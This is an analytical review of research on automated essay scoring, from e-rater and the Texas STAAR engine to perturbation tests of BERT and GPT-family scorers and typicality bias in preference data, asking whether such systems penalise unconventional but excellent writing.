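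The GRE and TOEFL have a safeguard that the practice website lacked. When e-rater's score is far from a human reader's, ETS sends the essay to further readers and typically discards the program's score. This should catch gibberish, and it should also correct the score of a brilliant essay that e-rater badly underrates, if the first reader recognises its quality.

### What ETS's detector did to real essays

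Cahill and colleagues then built a detector for essays from Perelman's generator. It used the same features as e-rater, but learned which combinations of values were typical of the nonsense essays. They trained it on 165,070 essays, a little over half of them nonsense, and it made no mistakes on another 41,260 test essays.

A detector trained to spot strange essays could easily flag good ones too, so the more important test used 434,656 essays from real examinations. The detector flagged 90 of them, according to the breakdown by task (the paper's abstract gives 76, which is the count for one task alone). Human readers had marked 58 of the 90 as unscorable or 0, 31 as 1, and one as 2, so no essay graded above 2 was flagged. In a high-stakes examination, a flag would only have sent the essay to another human reader.

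This null result offers unconventional writers limited reassurance. The detector checks for only one kind of unusual writing, orderly sentences filled with long, rare words, and few good writers would produce that even when experimenting.

Broader detectors could be more likely to flag real essays as nonsense. Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure of cohesion, the average estimated relatedness in meaning between every pair of content words in an essay. Nonsense essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, depending on the task, and real essays averaged 0.103 to 0.135. On the task where real essays had the lowest average, which asked candidates to compare two sources, many real essays had values as low as the nonsense ones.

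An essay that draws a brilliant connection between two distant subjects would probably also look incoherent on this measure. Deducting marks for low cohesion could stop some nonsense but also penalise that essay. Cahill and colleagues suggested the measure only as a possible addition to the detector, and wrote that the overlap needed more research.

Perelman argued that no candidate could run his generator during an examination, so ETS's detector solved a problem that did not exist. His essays were an extreme demonstration that e-rater ignores meaning, and detecting them does not fix that. He is right that the underlying weakness remained, and Cahill and colleagues themselves called for features that capture more of what good writing involves. But the detector's results also show that ETS could block this sort of nonsense without flagging good essays.

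### Edits that neural scorers missed

In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested whether five scorers, four of them neural, could detect when an essay stops making sense. Using the eight sets of school essays in a popular dataset, they added song lyrics, false statements or irrelevant sentences, deleted parts, damaged the grammar and shuffled the sentences. They also submitted essays from Perelman's generator.

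The edits affected up to a quarter of an essay. Human readers took off about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the automated scorers took off no more than 2 and in some tests added up to 1. Adding unrelated material raised the automated scores on average. Singla and colleagues call it "overstability" when a scorer's output hardly changes despite a clear change in the quality of the text.

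Every edit in this study was meant to make the essay worse, so the study could not find a penalty for excellent work. But a scorer that gives nearly the same score to a well-ordered essay and a shuffled version of it probably gives little credit for an unusually clever order. Whether that becomes a penalty depends on whether conventional essays can gain marks for qualities that the scorer does reward.

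In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) made eight kinds of edit to 1,100 TOEFL essays and measured the average change in the scores given by seven automated scorers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the scorers were BERT-family models, an older kind of language model, which the researchers had trained on graded essays. The other four, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, were given instructions but no graded examples. The table shows the range of average changes within each group for six of the edits.

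| Edit | BERT family | GPT and Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | −0.01 to −0.06 | −0.19 to −0.42 |
| Words swapped within sentences | −1.13 to −1.26 | −0.17 to −0.80 |
| Spelling mistakes added | −0.79 to −0.92 | −0.37 to −0.80 |
| Errors corrected | +0.99 to +1.03 | +0.58 to +0.92 |
| Richer vocabulary and more complex sentences | +0.24 to +0.42 | +0.27 to +1.19 |
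| Simpler vocabulary and sentences | −0.27 to −0.69 | −0.24 to +0.01 |

The BERT-type scorers' grades hardly changed when an essay's argument became incoherent, but fell by nearly a point when about 15% of its words were misspelled. Yet these scorers agreed with human graders much better than the GPT and Llama models did, with quadratic weighted kappas of about 0.74 against 0.30 to 0.41. A developer who chose a scorer by its agreement with people would have picked one whose grades barely depended on the order of the sentences. This is possible because in ordinary essays good organisation tends to come with good spelling and grammar, so a scorer can predict the grade from those.

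These qualities are least likely to occur together in unusual work. A story whose narrator writes in dialect may contain dozens of deliberate misspellings, and a scorer that treated them as accidental would deduct marks for something a good reader might admire. The BERT-type scorers would neither penalise nor reward an essay for deliberately holding back its main point until the end. These are guesses based on how random damage affected the scores, since Wang and colleagues did not test writers who broke the rules on purpose.

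The results for richer vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the essays. In an example from a second set of essays, it changed a pupil's hope to open a store into a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique". The larger Llama model raised its scores for the rewritten TOEFL essays by an average of 1.19 points, more than a quarter of the scale. Wang and colleagues treat a higher score as correct because the official marking guides reward a wide vocabulary and varied sentences. But they did not have people grade the rewritten essays, so nobody knows how much of the increase was deserved. GPT-4 Turbo also worked from corrected versions of the essays, so some of the gain may come from the corrections.

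Still, many readers would prefer "store" to "boutique". A scorer that adds a point for ornate wording puts a deliberately plain writer at a disadvantage, even though it deducts nothing for plainness.

Smaller changes in vocabulary may not have this effect. An earlier ETS experiment, which Cahill and colleagues summarise, replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays.

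### Tests on newer language models

The GPT and Llama models in that study are now several generations old. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer built on GPT-5 models, which avoided several of the older faults. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test that the scorer marks. The test asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. The language models check the answer for particular qualities, such as ways of resolving the conflict, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

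The 545 answers in the study had an average score of 3.11. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average to 2.82. In a 2025 study that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same trick raised scores from an older type of neural scorer by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Random typing errors made little difference until they affected about a third of the characters. Rewriting the answers so that a ten-year-old could read them only lowered the average to 3.00, so answers did not need elaborate prose to get a similar score from this scorer.

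Adding one stock sentence, which promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach, raised the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28. The sentence has some relevant content, because respect is part of what the test measures, and Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase. But a student who showed respect through an unusual and specific suggestion, without announcing it, would not get this increase unless the models detected that respect.

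The scorer gave much lower scores to answers that did not fit the question. The average fell to 1.69 when Walsh and Ivan matched answers with questions about a different skill, and to 2.38 when they used a different question about the same skill. These low scores were fair, because the answers belonged to other questions. The scorer might treat an original answer that approaches the question indirectly in the same way, but the study included no such answers. Its answers also averaged only 54 words, which leaves little room for excellent or unconventional writing.

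Language models can still be insensitive to quality in longer and more demanding texts. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), researchers altered the contribution, soundness or presentation of scientific papers and asked a language model to review them. The average overall rating fell by 0.04 to 0.07 on a ten-point scale. Altering the contribution lowered the contribution score by only 0.03 on a four-point scale. A reviewer this insensitive would probably be no harsher on an original paper than on a routine one, but would also give the original paper very little credit for its ideas.

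## Machine and human scores compared on real essays

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored a competition to see how well automated essay scorers could reproduce the marks that human readers had given in real school tests. Nine vendors took part, including ETS and Pearson, and the data were 22,029 answers to eight questions from six US states. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner concluded in a conference paper that automated scoring was "capable of producing scores similar to human scores". Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, reports that the University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, then announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy", and that *Inside Higher Ed* ran the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers". Most pupils are not trying to fool a computer, so a result like this could matter more than results from trick essays.

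### Did the machines match the readers?

Perelman's main objection is that the study compared each reader with the other reader, but each program with the final score. For four of the eight questions, the final score was the higher of the two readers' marks. Training on such scores pushes a program towards the higher mark in borderline cases, while readers have no reason to favour it. On those questions, the final scores averaged 0.12 to 0.18 points higher than the readers' own marks, on scales of only 0 to 3 or 0 to 4.

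On one question, the final score came from a single reader, so the second reader and the programs could be compared against the same score. The second reader agreed with it more closely than any program did. For ideas, organisation and style, the second reader's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.80, while the programs' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74.

The objection is weaker for the other three questions, where the final score combined both readers' marks. A combined mark contains less random error than a single reader's, so a program's correlation with it tends to be higher. Multiplying that correlation by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two readers, gives the program's approximate correlation with one reader. The median program's correlations with the final score were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. After the correction they are about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63, almost the same as the correlations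 between the two readers (0.73, 0.72 and 0.61).

Perelman also points out that readers matched each other exactly far more often than programs matched the final score. On at least one of these questions, though, an exact match was harder for the programs, because the final score had eleven possible marks and a reader's score had six. On three questions, therefore, the typical program agreed with a reader about as closely as a second reader did. It did clearly worse on the question where the target was a single reader's mark. Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests. According to Perelman, Shermis later told a journalist that major vendors had made this omission a condition of taking part.

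Even a fair comparison would have revealed little about unconventional excellence. Four of the questions tested whether pupils had understood a passage, and their marking guides did not cover the quality of the writing. Answers to five of the eight questions averaged under 175 words, and the organisers had removed all paragraph breaks. The final test used between 304 and 601 answers per question. If one in 200 was both unusual and excellent, each test set contained two or three such answers, too few to affect average agreement much.

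### Open questions and blind experts

Scoring programs probably work best on narrow questions. McCurry (2010), in *Can machine scoring deal with broad and open writing tests*, points out that claims of human-level agreement usually rest on specific and constrained tasks. He found that two scoring programs graded a broad and open writing test less reliably than human markers did. This is consistent with programs handling variety badly, but it is only weak evidence that they penalise unconventional writing, because an unreliable program can score essays too high as often as too low.

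In *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) examined the direction of large disagreements between human and machine scores, and which score was better. They drew four samples of 60 essays by American eighth-graders on which a human reader and an experimental version of e-rater differed markedly. The reader gave the higher score in 40% to 50% of each sample, so e-rater was more generous than the reader at least as often as it was harsher.

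Nine writing experts then judged these essays without knowing which score came from the reader. In three of the four samples, their marks correlated with the reader's at 0.80 to 0.86 and with e-rater's at 0.28 to 0.52. In the fourth, the difference between the two correlations was small enough to be due to chance. When a reader and this version of e-rater disagreed sharply, the reader's scores usually agreed better with the experts' marks.

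The experts also gave lower scores on average than the readers in all four samples. Most of their written comments were about faults that one of the two scores did not reflect, such as thin development or an answer that just copied the question. Overrated weak essays were evidently common. The essays that e-rater underrated may have included some good unconventional ones, but a large gap between two scores does not show whether an essay was excellent or average.

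E-rater's style feature counts repeated words and very short sentences as errors, and the experts feared that it would penalise Hemingway's short sentences or the repetitions in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. When they chose the weights themselves, they gave this feature only 3% to 6% of the total, which would limit the penalty.

Length looks like a bigger risk. Readers' scores correlated with the number of words at 0.57 on one question and 0.66 on the other, while scores from the four versions of e-rater in the study correlated with it at 0.73 to 0.87. A pupil who made a brilliant case in half the usual length would probably have lost marks from all four versions.

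### Other signs of writing ability

Comparing human and machine scores will not expose a fault they share, so Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, looked for evidence from outside the test. They had two GRE essays from each of about 900 prospective graduate students, along with the students' grades, samples of their coursework and lists of their writing accomplishments.

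Two readers' scores correlated with the quality of the coursework at 0.38, a single reader's at 0.31 and e-rater's at 0.24. For grades in courses that required a lot of writing, the correlations were 0.34, 0.29 and 0.27 respectively. All of these are low, partly because the outside measures were themselves unreliable. E-rater's scores seem to have reflected writing ability somewhat less well than a single reader's did. The accomplishments, which included published articles, are perhaps the closest measure of exceptional writing in the data. Neither method predicted them usefully (0.07 for two readers and 0.09 for e-rater).

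In the same data, the readers' average scores put 43 students in the lowest band (1 to 2 out of 6) and 38 in the highest (5.25 to 6). E-rater's averages for these two groups were as follows.

| E-rater's average over two essays | Students in the readers' lowest band | Students in the readers' highest band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4.5 to 5 | 0 | 21 |
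| 5.5 to 6 | 0 | 10 |

E-rater put only 10 of the 38 best writers in the top band and only 10 of the 43 weakest in the bottom band, so compression of scores toward the middle of the scale explains its apparent harshness to the best writers well. Some of the shortfall in the top band is due to rounding, because e-rater's average moved in half-point steps and could not match a readers' average of 5.25.

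E-rater made large errors more often on the weakest writers than on the strongest. It overrated 16 of the 43 weakest by at least a point and underrated 7 of the 38 strongest by that much. Some of those seven may have been unconventional writers, and others may have been lucky with their human readers, as people at the top of any noisy ranking tend to be.

### Essays unlike the training data

Later versions of e-rater check whether an essay is unusual before anyone relies on the score. *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked in a high-stakes English test with more than 2 million essays, scored from 0 to 5. One check compares an essay's length, vocabulary and similar properties with those of the training essays, and flags the essay if they differ too much. It flagged 0.95% of the test essays, or at least 19,000.

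Those essays had an average final score of 2.65. The average was 0.04 for essays that the first human reader had rejected as unscorable, and 1.09 for essays that e-rater flagged because one of its components, such as the grammar parser, had trouble. Yoon and colleagues write that the check for dissimilar essays errs on the side of caution and sometimes flags perfectly reasonable ones.

A scorer therefore has little reason to assume that an essay is worthless because it is unlike the training data. This weakens the base-rate explanation of a penalty, in which a scorer marks down unusual work because most of it is bad. A milder version could still hold if unflagged essays averaged, say, 3.3, but the published table doesn't give their average. It also doesn't show how e-rater would have scored the flagged essays, because ETS sent them to a person.

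A flag does not necessarily mean that the program's score is wrong. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty in the e-rater*, found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others at detecting essays it was likely to score differently from human readers. E-rater had relatively little difficulty scoring three of the four tasks they studied.

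### Texas in spring 2024

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers one of the largest uses of automated scoring. Pupils at eight levels, from grade 3 to the early years of high school, submitted about 3.2 million essays, with one question per level. Cambium Assessment's scoring engine gave each essay up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions. Human readers also scored 29% of the essays, and their scores replaced the engine's.

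The engine did well by the usual standards. On a random sample of around 30,000 to 42,000 essays per question, its kappas with the human score ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas and from 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions. The spread of its scores was on average only about 2% smaller than that of the human scores. In this sample, it gave fewer top marks than people did on some questions and more on others.

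The training data may have been short of unusual essays. Cambium used between 2,515 and 8,144 essays per question to retrain and check the engine during the test season. The agency mentions in a footnote that the two readers had agreed on most of these essays. Readers probably disagree more often about unusual essays, so this selection would tend to leave them out.

#### Unfamiliar vocabulary

The engine flagged an essay for unfamiliar vocabulary if too small a share of its words appeared in the training essays. Expert readers marked all of the flagged essays, about 5,600 in total. Depending on the grade, they gave 97% to 100% of these essays a 0 for ideas. Most of the exceptions were in grade 3, where a few dozen essays received a 1 or a 2.

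The flag did well here, as did ETS's nonsense detector, which caught almost nothing that readers thought deserved a mark. But a good writer would seldom trigger the flag. Even Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" consists mostly of ordinary English words, and a pupil needs no rare words to write an essay as a letter from the future or as an argument between two chairs.

The agency is considering whether to stop sending these essays to people. The engine would then presumably give them an automatic 0, as it does with the other categories that people don't read. At the 2024 rates, about 70 essays would have lost a point or more.

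#### Essays that the engine was unsure about

A second statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score, and a person marks the essays in the lowest tenth. Texas used both an earlier and a retrained version of the engine, and either could send an essay to a person, so this rule applied to 16.5% of the essays.

On these low-confidence essays, the engine's scores had a smaller spread than the human scores on all 16 measures (ideas and conventions for each of the eight questions). For grade 6 ideas, the standard deviation was 1.41 for the engine and 1.94 for people. Averaged over the 16 measures, the engine's spread was about 19% smaller. The engine's average scores showed no consistent bias, as they were lower than the human averages on seven measures and higher on nine.

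The distributions in the agency's appendix show the same narrowing. The engine gave fewer zeros than human scorers did on every measure, and fewer top marks on every measure except grade 3 ideas, where both figures round to 0%. The table shows five examples, as percentages of the low-confidence essays.

| Measure | Zeros from people | Zeros from the engine | Top marks from people | Top marks from the engine |
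|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 ideas | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Grade 6 ideas | 41 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Grade 7 ideas | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Grade 9 conventions | 12 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| Grade 10 conventions | 23 | 11 | 22 | 5 |

The engine's shortage of top scores was worst for conventions. For ideas, its scores were less spread out than people's mainly because it gave fewer low scores. In grade 7, for example, people and the engine each gave 17% of the essays a 5 or a 6, even though the engine gave fewer 6s.

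This looks like compression, but random errors by the readers exaggerate it. Texas normally adds two readers' marks together, and each reader's errors widen the spread of the totals. If the two readers' errors are independent, the spread without them would be roughly

2 × s × √r

where s is the standard deviation of one reader's marks and r is the correlation between the readers. For grade 6 ideas, s was about 1.0 and the kappa between readers, which is close to r here, was 0.64. The result is 1.6. Noise therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap between 1.94 and 1.41. On nearly all the other measures, the same estimate removes the gap completely.

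The engine could compress scores even if the spreads were equal, because its errors widen the spread of its scores. A better test is how much the engine's average score rises when the true score rises by one point. A rough estimate from the published agreement figures is 0.7 points for grade 6 ideas, so an essay three points above the average would lose nearly one point. Estimates for the other measures range from about 0.7 to 1, with almost no loss in grades 3 and 7. The compression seems to be real but milder than the raw spreads suggest.

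Whatever its size, this compression affected low-confidence essays, which are not the same group as unconventional excellent ones. The confidence model uses only the pattern of the engine's outputs to detect signs that the engine could easily have given a different mark. An ordinary essay on the border between a 3 and a 4 can produce those signs.

In seven of the eight grades, people gave the top mark for ideas to a smaller share of the low-confidence essays than of the random sample. In grade 6, the shares were 5% and 15%. The engine was apparently more confident about excellent essays than about most others, which is reassuring if those essays were conventional and the engine scored them correctly. But if the engine confidently gave an unconventional, excellent essay a 3, that essay would not be in the low-confidence group.

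A smaller group, the essays that the engine sent to experts, may be more relevant. The engine combines two models, and it sent an essay to an expert if the models' scores were more than a point apart, or if the essay was very short but scored above the minimum. It sent nearly 30,000 essays. The experts gave many of them low marks, but they gave 7% of the grade 6 essays the full 6 points for ideas, and several hundred essays across all grades got full marks. If one model rates an essay highly, the other doesn't, and an expert considers it excellent, the essay is a plausible candidate for unconventional excellence. The agency published only the experts' scores for these essays, so the size of the engine's error is unknown.

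### Sending doubtful essays to people

Texas and ETS both have a person mark unusual essays. This is a sensible remedy because nobody has to define what makes strange writing good, and it costs far less than having people read every essay. If the program flags the essays it might have scored wrongly and the reader is good, the writer's score does not suffer.

How much protection this gives depends on how the program is used. Yoon and colleagues distinguish three uses: tests in which people read most or all of the essays, tests in which they read only a fraction, and practice tools in which nobody reads them. On the high-stakes test they describe, a person read every essay before e-rater scored it. A practice tool gives a flagged essay either no score or a score with a warning that it is unreliable. An unconventional pupil who uses such a tool every week may learn to write more conventionally.

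The Texas system is weakest when the engine underrates an essay and neither the confidence model nor any other check flags it. A person will then see the essay only if it falls into the random sample, which covered 9% of the essays. Random checks can show that the engine is accurate on average, but they can't correct scores outside the sample.

Better checks for unusualness would help, and e-rater's comparison with its training essays is closer to what is needed than a confidence score. But it compares measurable properties such as length and vocabulary, so it would be unlikely to flag an essay with a highly original argument if its length and words were ordinary.

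Some rules also limit what any reader can reward. Texas gives a 0 to essays of eight words or fewer without a human reading them. Its readers have a special code for answers that are not in prose, so a superb poem would probably get that code. Cambium excludes essays with such codes both when it trains the engine and when it measures agreement, so a poem coded this way would not affect the engine's published accuracy.

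People also find some essays harder to mark. *Features of difficult-to-score essays* (2016) found that an essay's length and the variety of its vocabulary affect how hard it is for human raters to score accurately. On the low-confidence essays in Texas, the two readers gave exactly the same mark for ideas only 49% to 63% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% in the random sample. If people score these essays instead of the engine, their errors will probably be smaller than the engine's, but not negligible.

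### Differences between groups of writers

Testing agencies rarely record whether an essay is unconventional, but they do record facts about its writer, such as whether a pupil is still learning English. These pupils may write in ways that differ from most of the training essays, so their scores offer some evidence about another kind of unusual writing.

Agencies usually express the gap between human and machine scores as a standardised mean difference, which is the average human score minus the average machine score, divided by the spread of the scores. A positive value means the machine was harsher. These are the averages for the Texas essays in the random sample.

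| Pupils | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning English ("emergent bilingual") | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Black | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Latino | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| White | −0.02 | 0.03 |

All of these differences are tiny, and the agency's limit is 0.15. Compared with the readers' scores, the engine's were very slightly more favourable to pupils learning English than to White pupils. The largest gap for any of these groups on a single question was 0.15, in grade 3, where the engine gave White pupils lower scores for conventions than the readers did. Compression could cause such small differences, because it tends to lower the scores of groups that do well and raise those of groups that do badly.

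This null result is useful, but pupils learning English wrote between a fifth and a quarter of the essays in each grade, so the engine had plenty of examples to learn from. A style that appears in one essay in a thousand is a harder case. The group averages could also stay the same if an engine underrated a group's best writers and overrated its weakest.

Other programs have produced larger gaps. On the GRE, e-rater's average scores for some demographic groups differed notably from those of human readers, but ETS used e-rater only as a check there, so the differences did not harm candidates' results. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), as summarised by Barkaoui and Woodworth, found that, compared with human readers, e-rater seemed less severe on language errors, gave too much credit for organisation and development, and occasionally gave too little for content. This would help a writer who follows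 a familiar structure, even with some mistakes in grammar, and hurt one with original ideas and a loose structure, whatever their demographic group.

Bennett and Ben-Simon found few consistent differences between groups, except that the two versions of e-rater with expert-chosen weights gave boys slightly lower scores than the human readers did. Changing the weights can therefore shift scores for a whole group of writers even when nobody intends it.

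### Language models and creativity scores

Language models can also compress scores, as Gemma did with the TOEFL essays. Mathew and colleagues found a tendency to mark down longer essays with small errors, which could be a separate problem for ambitious writers. Someone who attempts a complicated structure or an unfamiliar form has more opportunities to make small mistakes. If a model deducts marks for each mistake and gives little credit for the attempt, a safer essay will score higher. This would penalise ambition more than unusualness, and a writer who took the same risks without mistakes might avoid the penalty.

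Bennett and Ben-Simon also mention a 2002 study in which a later version of Ellis Page's program scored essays separately for creativity, content, organisation, style and mechanics. Its developers did not disclose which features went into each score. If they trained the creativity score on readers' ratings, as Page did in the 1960s, it predicts what readers usually find creative, and an essay that is creative in an entirely new way could still do badly. Even an accurate creativity score would help the writer only if it counted towards the final grade.

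## Whether human readers themselves undervalue unconventional work

An automated scorer that perfectly reproduced human readers' grades would also reproduce their tastes, so some of the penalty for unconventional work may already be in the grades it is trained on.

### Professional essays in a pile of student work

In his foreword to Shermis and Burstein's handbook, the educational psychologist Carl Bereiter recalls that a researcher in the 1980s mixed essays by professional writers with essays by students. Readers who gave each essay a single overall grade did not give the professionals especially high marks. Bereiter credits the work to Sarah Friedman, probably the writing researcher Sarah Warshauer Freedman. He gives no numbers, so the professionals may have scored somewhat better than the students or no better.

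The readers may have missed what was good about the professional essays, but there are more ordinary explanations. If good students already scored near the top of the scale, the professionals could not score much higher. Some professionals may also have written good essays that did not answer the question. And much professional writing is conventional, so even if the readers did undervalue these essays, it need not be because they were unconventional.

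Bereiter took the result as a sign that programs could improve on ordinary graders. He suggested asking reputable professionals to write essays to the same specifications as the students, and training a program to tell the two groups' essays apart. The program would no longer depend on the graders' tastes, but it would reward resemblance to professionals' writing, so a brilliant student essay unlike anything a professional would write could still score badly. The program might also pick up differences unrelated to quality, such as the cultural references of a forty-year-old.

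In a halo effect, a reader's general impression of a text influences every judgement about it. The editor of a scholarly journal said that reviewers never recommended a badly written article, but always objected to its content rather than its writing. Similarly, a reader who dislikes an essay's odd opening might find its argument weak, though one who loves the opening might be too generous about the rest.

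### How far expert readers disagree

Readers grade student writing very differently when nobody tells them what to look for. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers came from six fields and included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31.

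The range of grades overstates the disagreement, because with 53 readers a single eccentric can add a grade to the list. The correlation is a better measure, and it is still well below the 0.44 to 0.61 that Page found among his four teachers. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half the variation in grades to chance or individual readers' preferences. In the rest they found a substantial core of agreement about merit, along with five "schools of thought" about what matters in writing. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

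Averaging many readers removes most of the randomness. If r is the correlation between two readers, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n of them as

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between readers is 0.31, the reliability of their average score is 0.47 for two readers and 0.96 for 53. A second panel of 53 similar people would produce almost the same averages. But a stable average can hide a division of taste. Suppose a fifth of the readers have similar tastes and love a certain essay, giving it a 9, while everyone else gives it a 5. Its average is 5.8, so it ranks below a competent essay that everybody gives a 6.

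Whether that is a mistake depends on who the qualified readers are, and agreement statistics can't settle it. Diederich's results show that a developer who picks readers for the training grades is also choosing a standard of good writing. They don't show that any of the schools preferred conventional writing.

### When ignoring brilliance is correct

Testing programmes reduce this disagreement by training their readers to apply a marking guide, or rubric. The rubric also gives readers a reason to ignore some kinds of brilliance. *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, from NCIEA, a US non-profit that advises on testing, describes a hypothetical question in which candidates must use a table of facts about wind, solar, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel energy to defend one source. An answer full of humour and symbolism might charm a reader into overlooking the facts it leaves out,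 which would be unfair to candidates who followed the instructions. A scoring program would arguably be right to treat the jokes as off-topic.

This is convincing for that question, but less so for an open-ended essay prompt, where originality may be missing from the guide only because readers could not agree about it. The same principle also means that a reader who may not add marks for wit that the guide doesn't mention shouldn't deduct any for an odd structure that it doesn't forbid.

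A program that ignores jokes doesn't necessarily follow the guide either, because it learns from human scores. If charmed readers gave funny answers high marks and the program could detect humour, it would learn to reward it. The defence therefore depends on how well the human readers kept to the guide, and NCIEA concedes that the usual checks on those readers are trusted partly on faith.

So a penalty can come from the scoring guide, from how readers apply it, or from the scoring program. The invented grades below are for two essays that qualified readers consider equally good.

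| Source of the grade | Unusual essay | Conventional essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified readers, judging freely | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The marking guide, applied exactly | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Trained readers | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| The program | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2 |

The scoring guide accounts for one point of the two-point penalty, and the readers and the program add half a point each. A study that compared the program with the trained readers would find only the program's half point, which is also the most a better program could remove. To remove the other point and a half, the testing agency would have to retrain its readers and rewrite the guide. It might reasonably refuse to change the guide if the test is meant to measure something narrower than good writing. Texas made this kind of choice when it gave its readers a special code for answers not written in prose.

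The fairness argument is much weaker for reward models, because people who compare two poems by a chatbot are not ranking candidates who prepared under published rules. If the request was simply for a good poem, a quality that nobody thought to list in the instructions may be what makes one poem better.

### Typicality bias in preference data

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these habits give the people who label language models' answers a typicality bias in favour of familiar text. They think it is a major reason why trained models' answers vary so little. Their equation for the reward that labellers' choices imply is

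r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model (a language model fresh from pretraining) gives to that answer. The number α measures how much predictability alone adds to the reward. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when labellers compare two answers to the same prompt. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

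*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The estimate uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Two large base models supplied each answer's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). The negative of this average is the answer's surprise score, which is low for predictable text. A Bradley-Terry regression then tested whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

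Raters did favour the more predictable answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In the Llama results, a lead of one standard deviation in predictability is about 0.62, so the tokens of one answer were typically 1.85 times as probable as those of the other. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.57 gives a reward gap of 0.35, so the more predictable answer would win about 59% of the time. When a second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

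These estimates don't quite fit the equation because they use the average log-probability per token, while the equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.62 adds up to 124, and an α of 0.57 would turn that into a reward gap of about 71, so large that no unusual answer would ever win. The regression supports the direction of the effect, but its estimate of 0.57 isn't suitable for calculating how strongly training would amplify the bias.

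The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Chance would be 50%. The table gives the range across five base models.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer 2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
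| Skywork Preference | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

The text of the paper gives the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but the lowest figure in its chart is 1.6 points. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the evidence from the summaries is weak for some base models. The pattern is at least as strong in GPT-4's choices as in people's. GPT-4 may have learned the bias from human labellers, but something other than human psychology could be causing the pattern in both.

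### What else could produce the coefficient

The most likely alternative explanation is that predictable answers are often better. The comparison across four datasets did not adjust for quality. The HelpSteer analysis adjusted for correctness, but a correct answer can still be badly organised, irrelevant or clumsily worded. Such faults make text both less probable and less helpful, so some of the typicality bias estimated by the regression may be good judgement by the raters.

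This is a serious possibility because improbable text is often defective. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research on temperature, a setting that makes a language model choose less probable words more often. Higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel the text seemed to readers, and more strongly related to incoherence. Other research in the same review found that quality is lower in both the most and the least predictable generated text. A single coefficient cannot represent that pattern, and it could be positive because labellers rightly rejected many incoherent answers, even if they had no objection to a surprising and well-made one.

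Length may also explain part of the result. Later words in a text are usually easier to predict because the model has more context for them, so longer answers tend to have a higher average probability per token. If labellers like longer answers, part of that preference will appear as a preference for predictable text, because the regression had no separate term for length.

Errors in the correctness ratings could bias the estimate upwards or downwards. If the more predictable of two answers with the same correctness rating is usually the better one, it deserves its extra helpfulness, and the estimate overstates the bias. But labellers who like a familiar answer may also rate it as more correct than it is, which is a halo effect. Matching answers by correctness then removes part of the preference the researchers were trying to measure, making the estimate too low.

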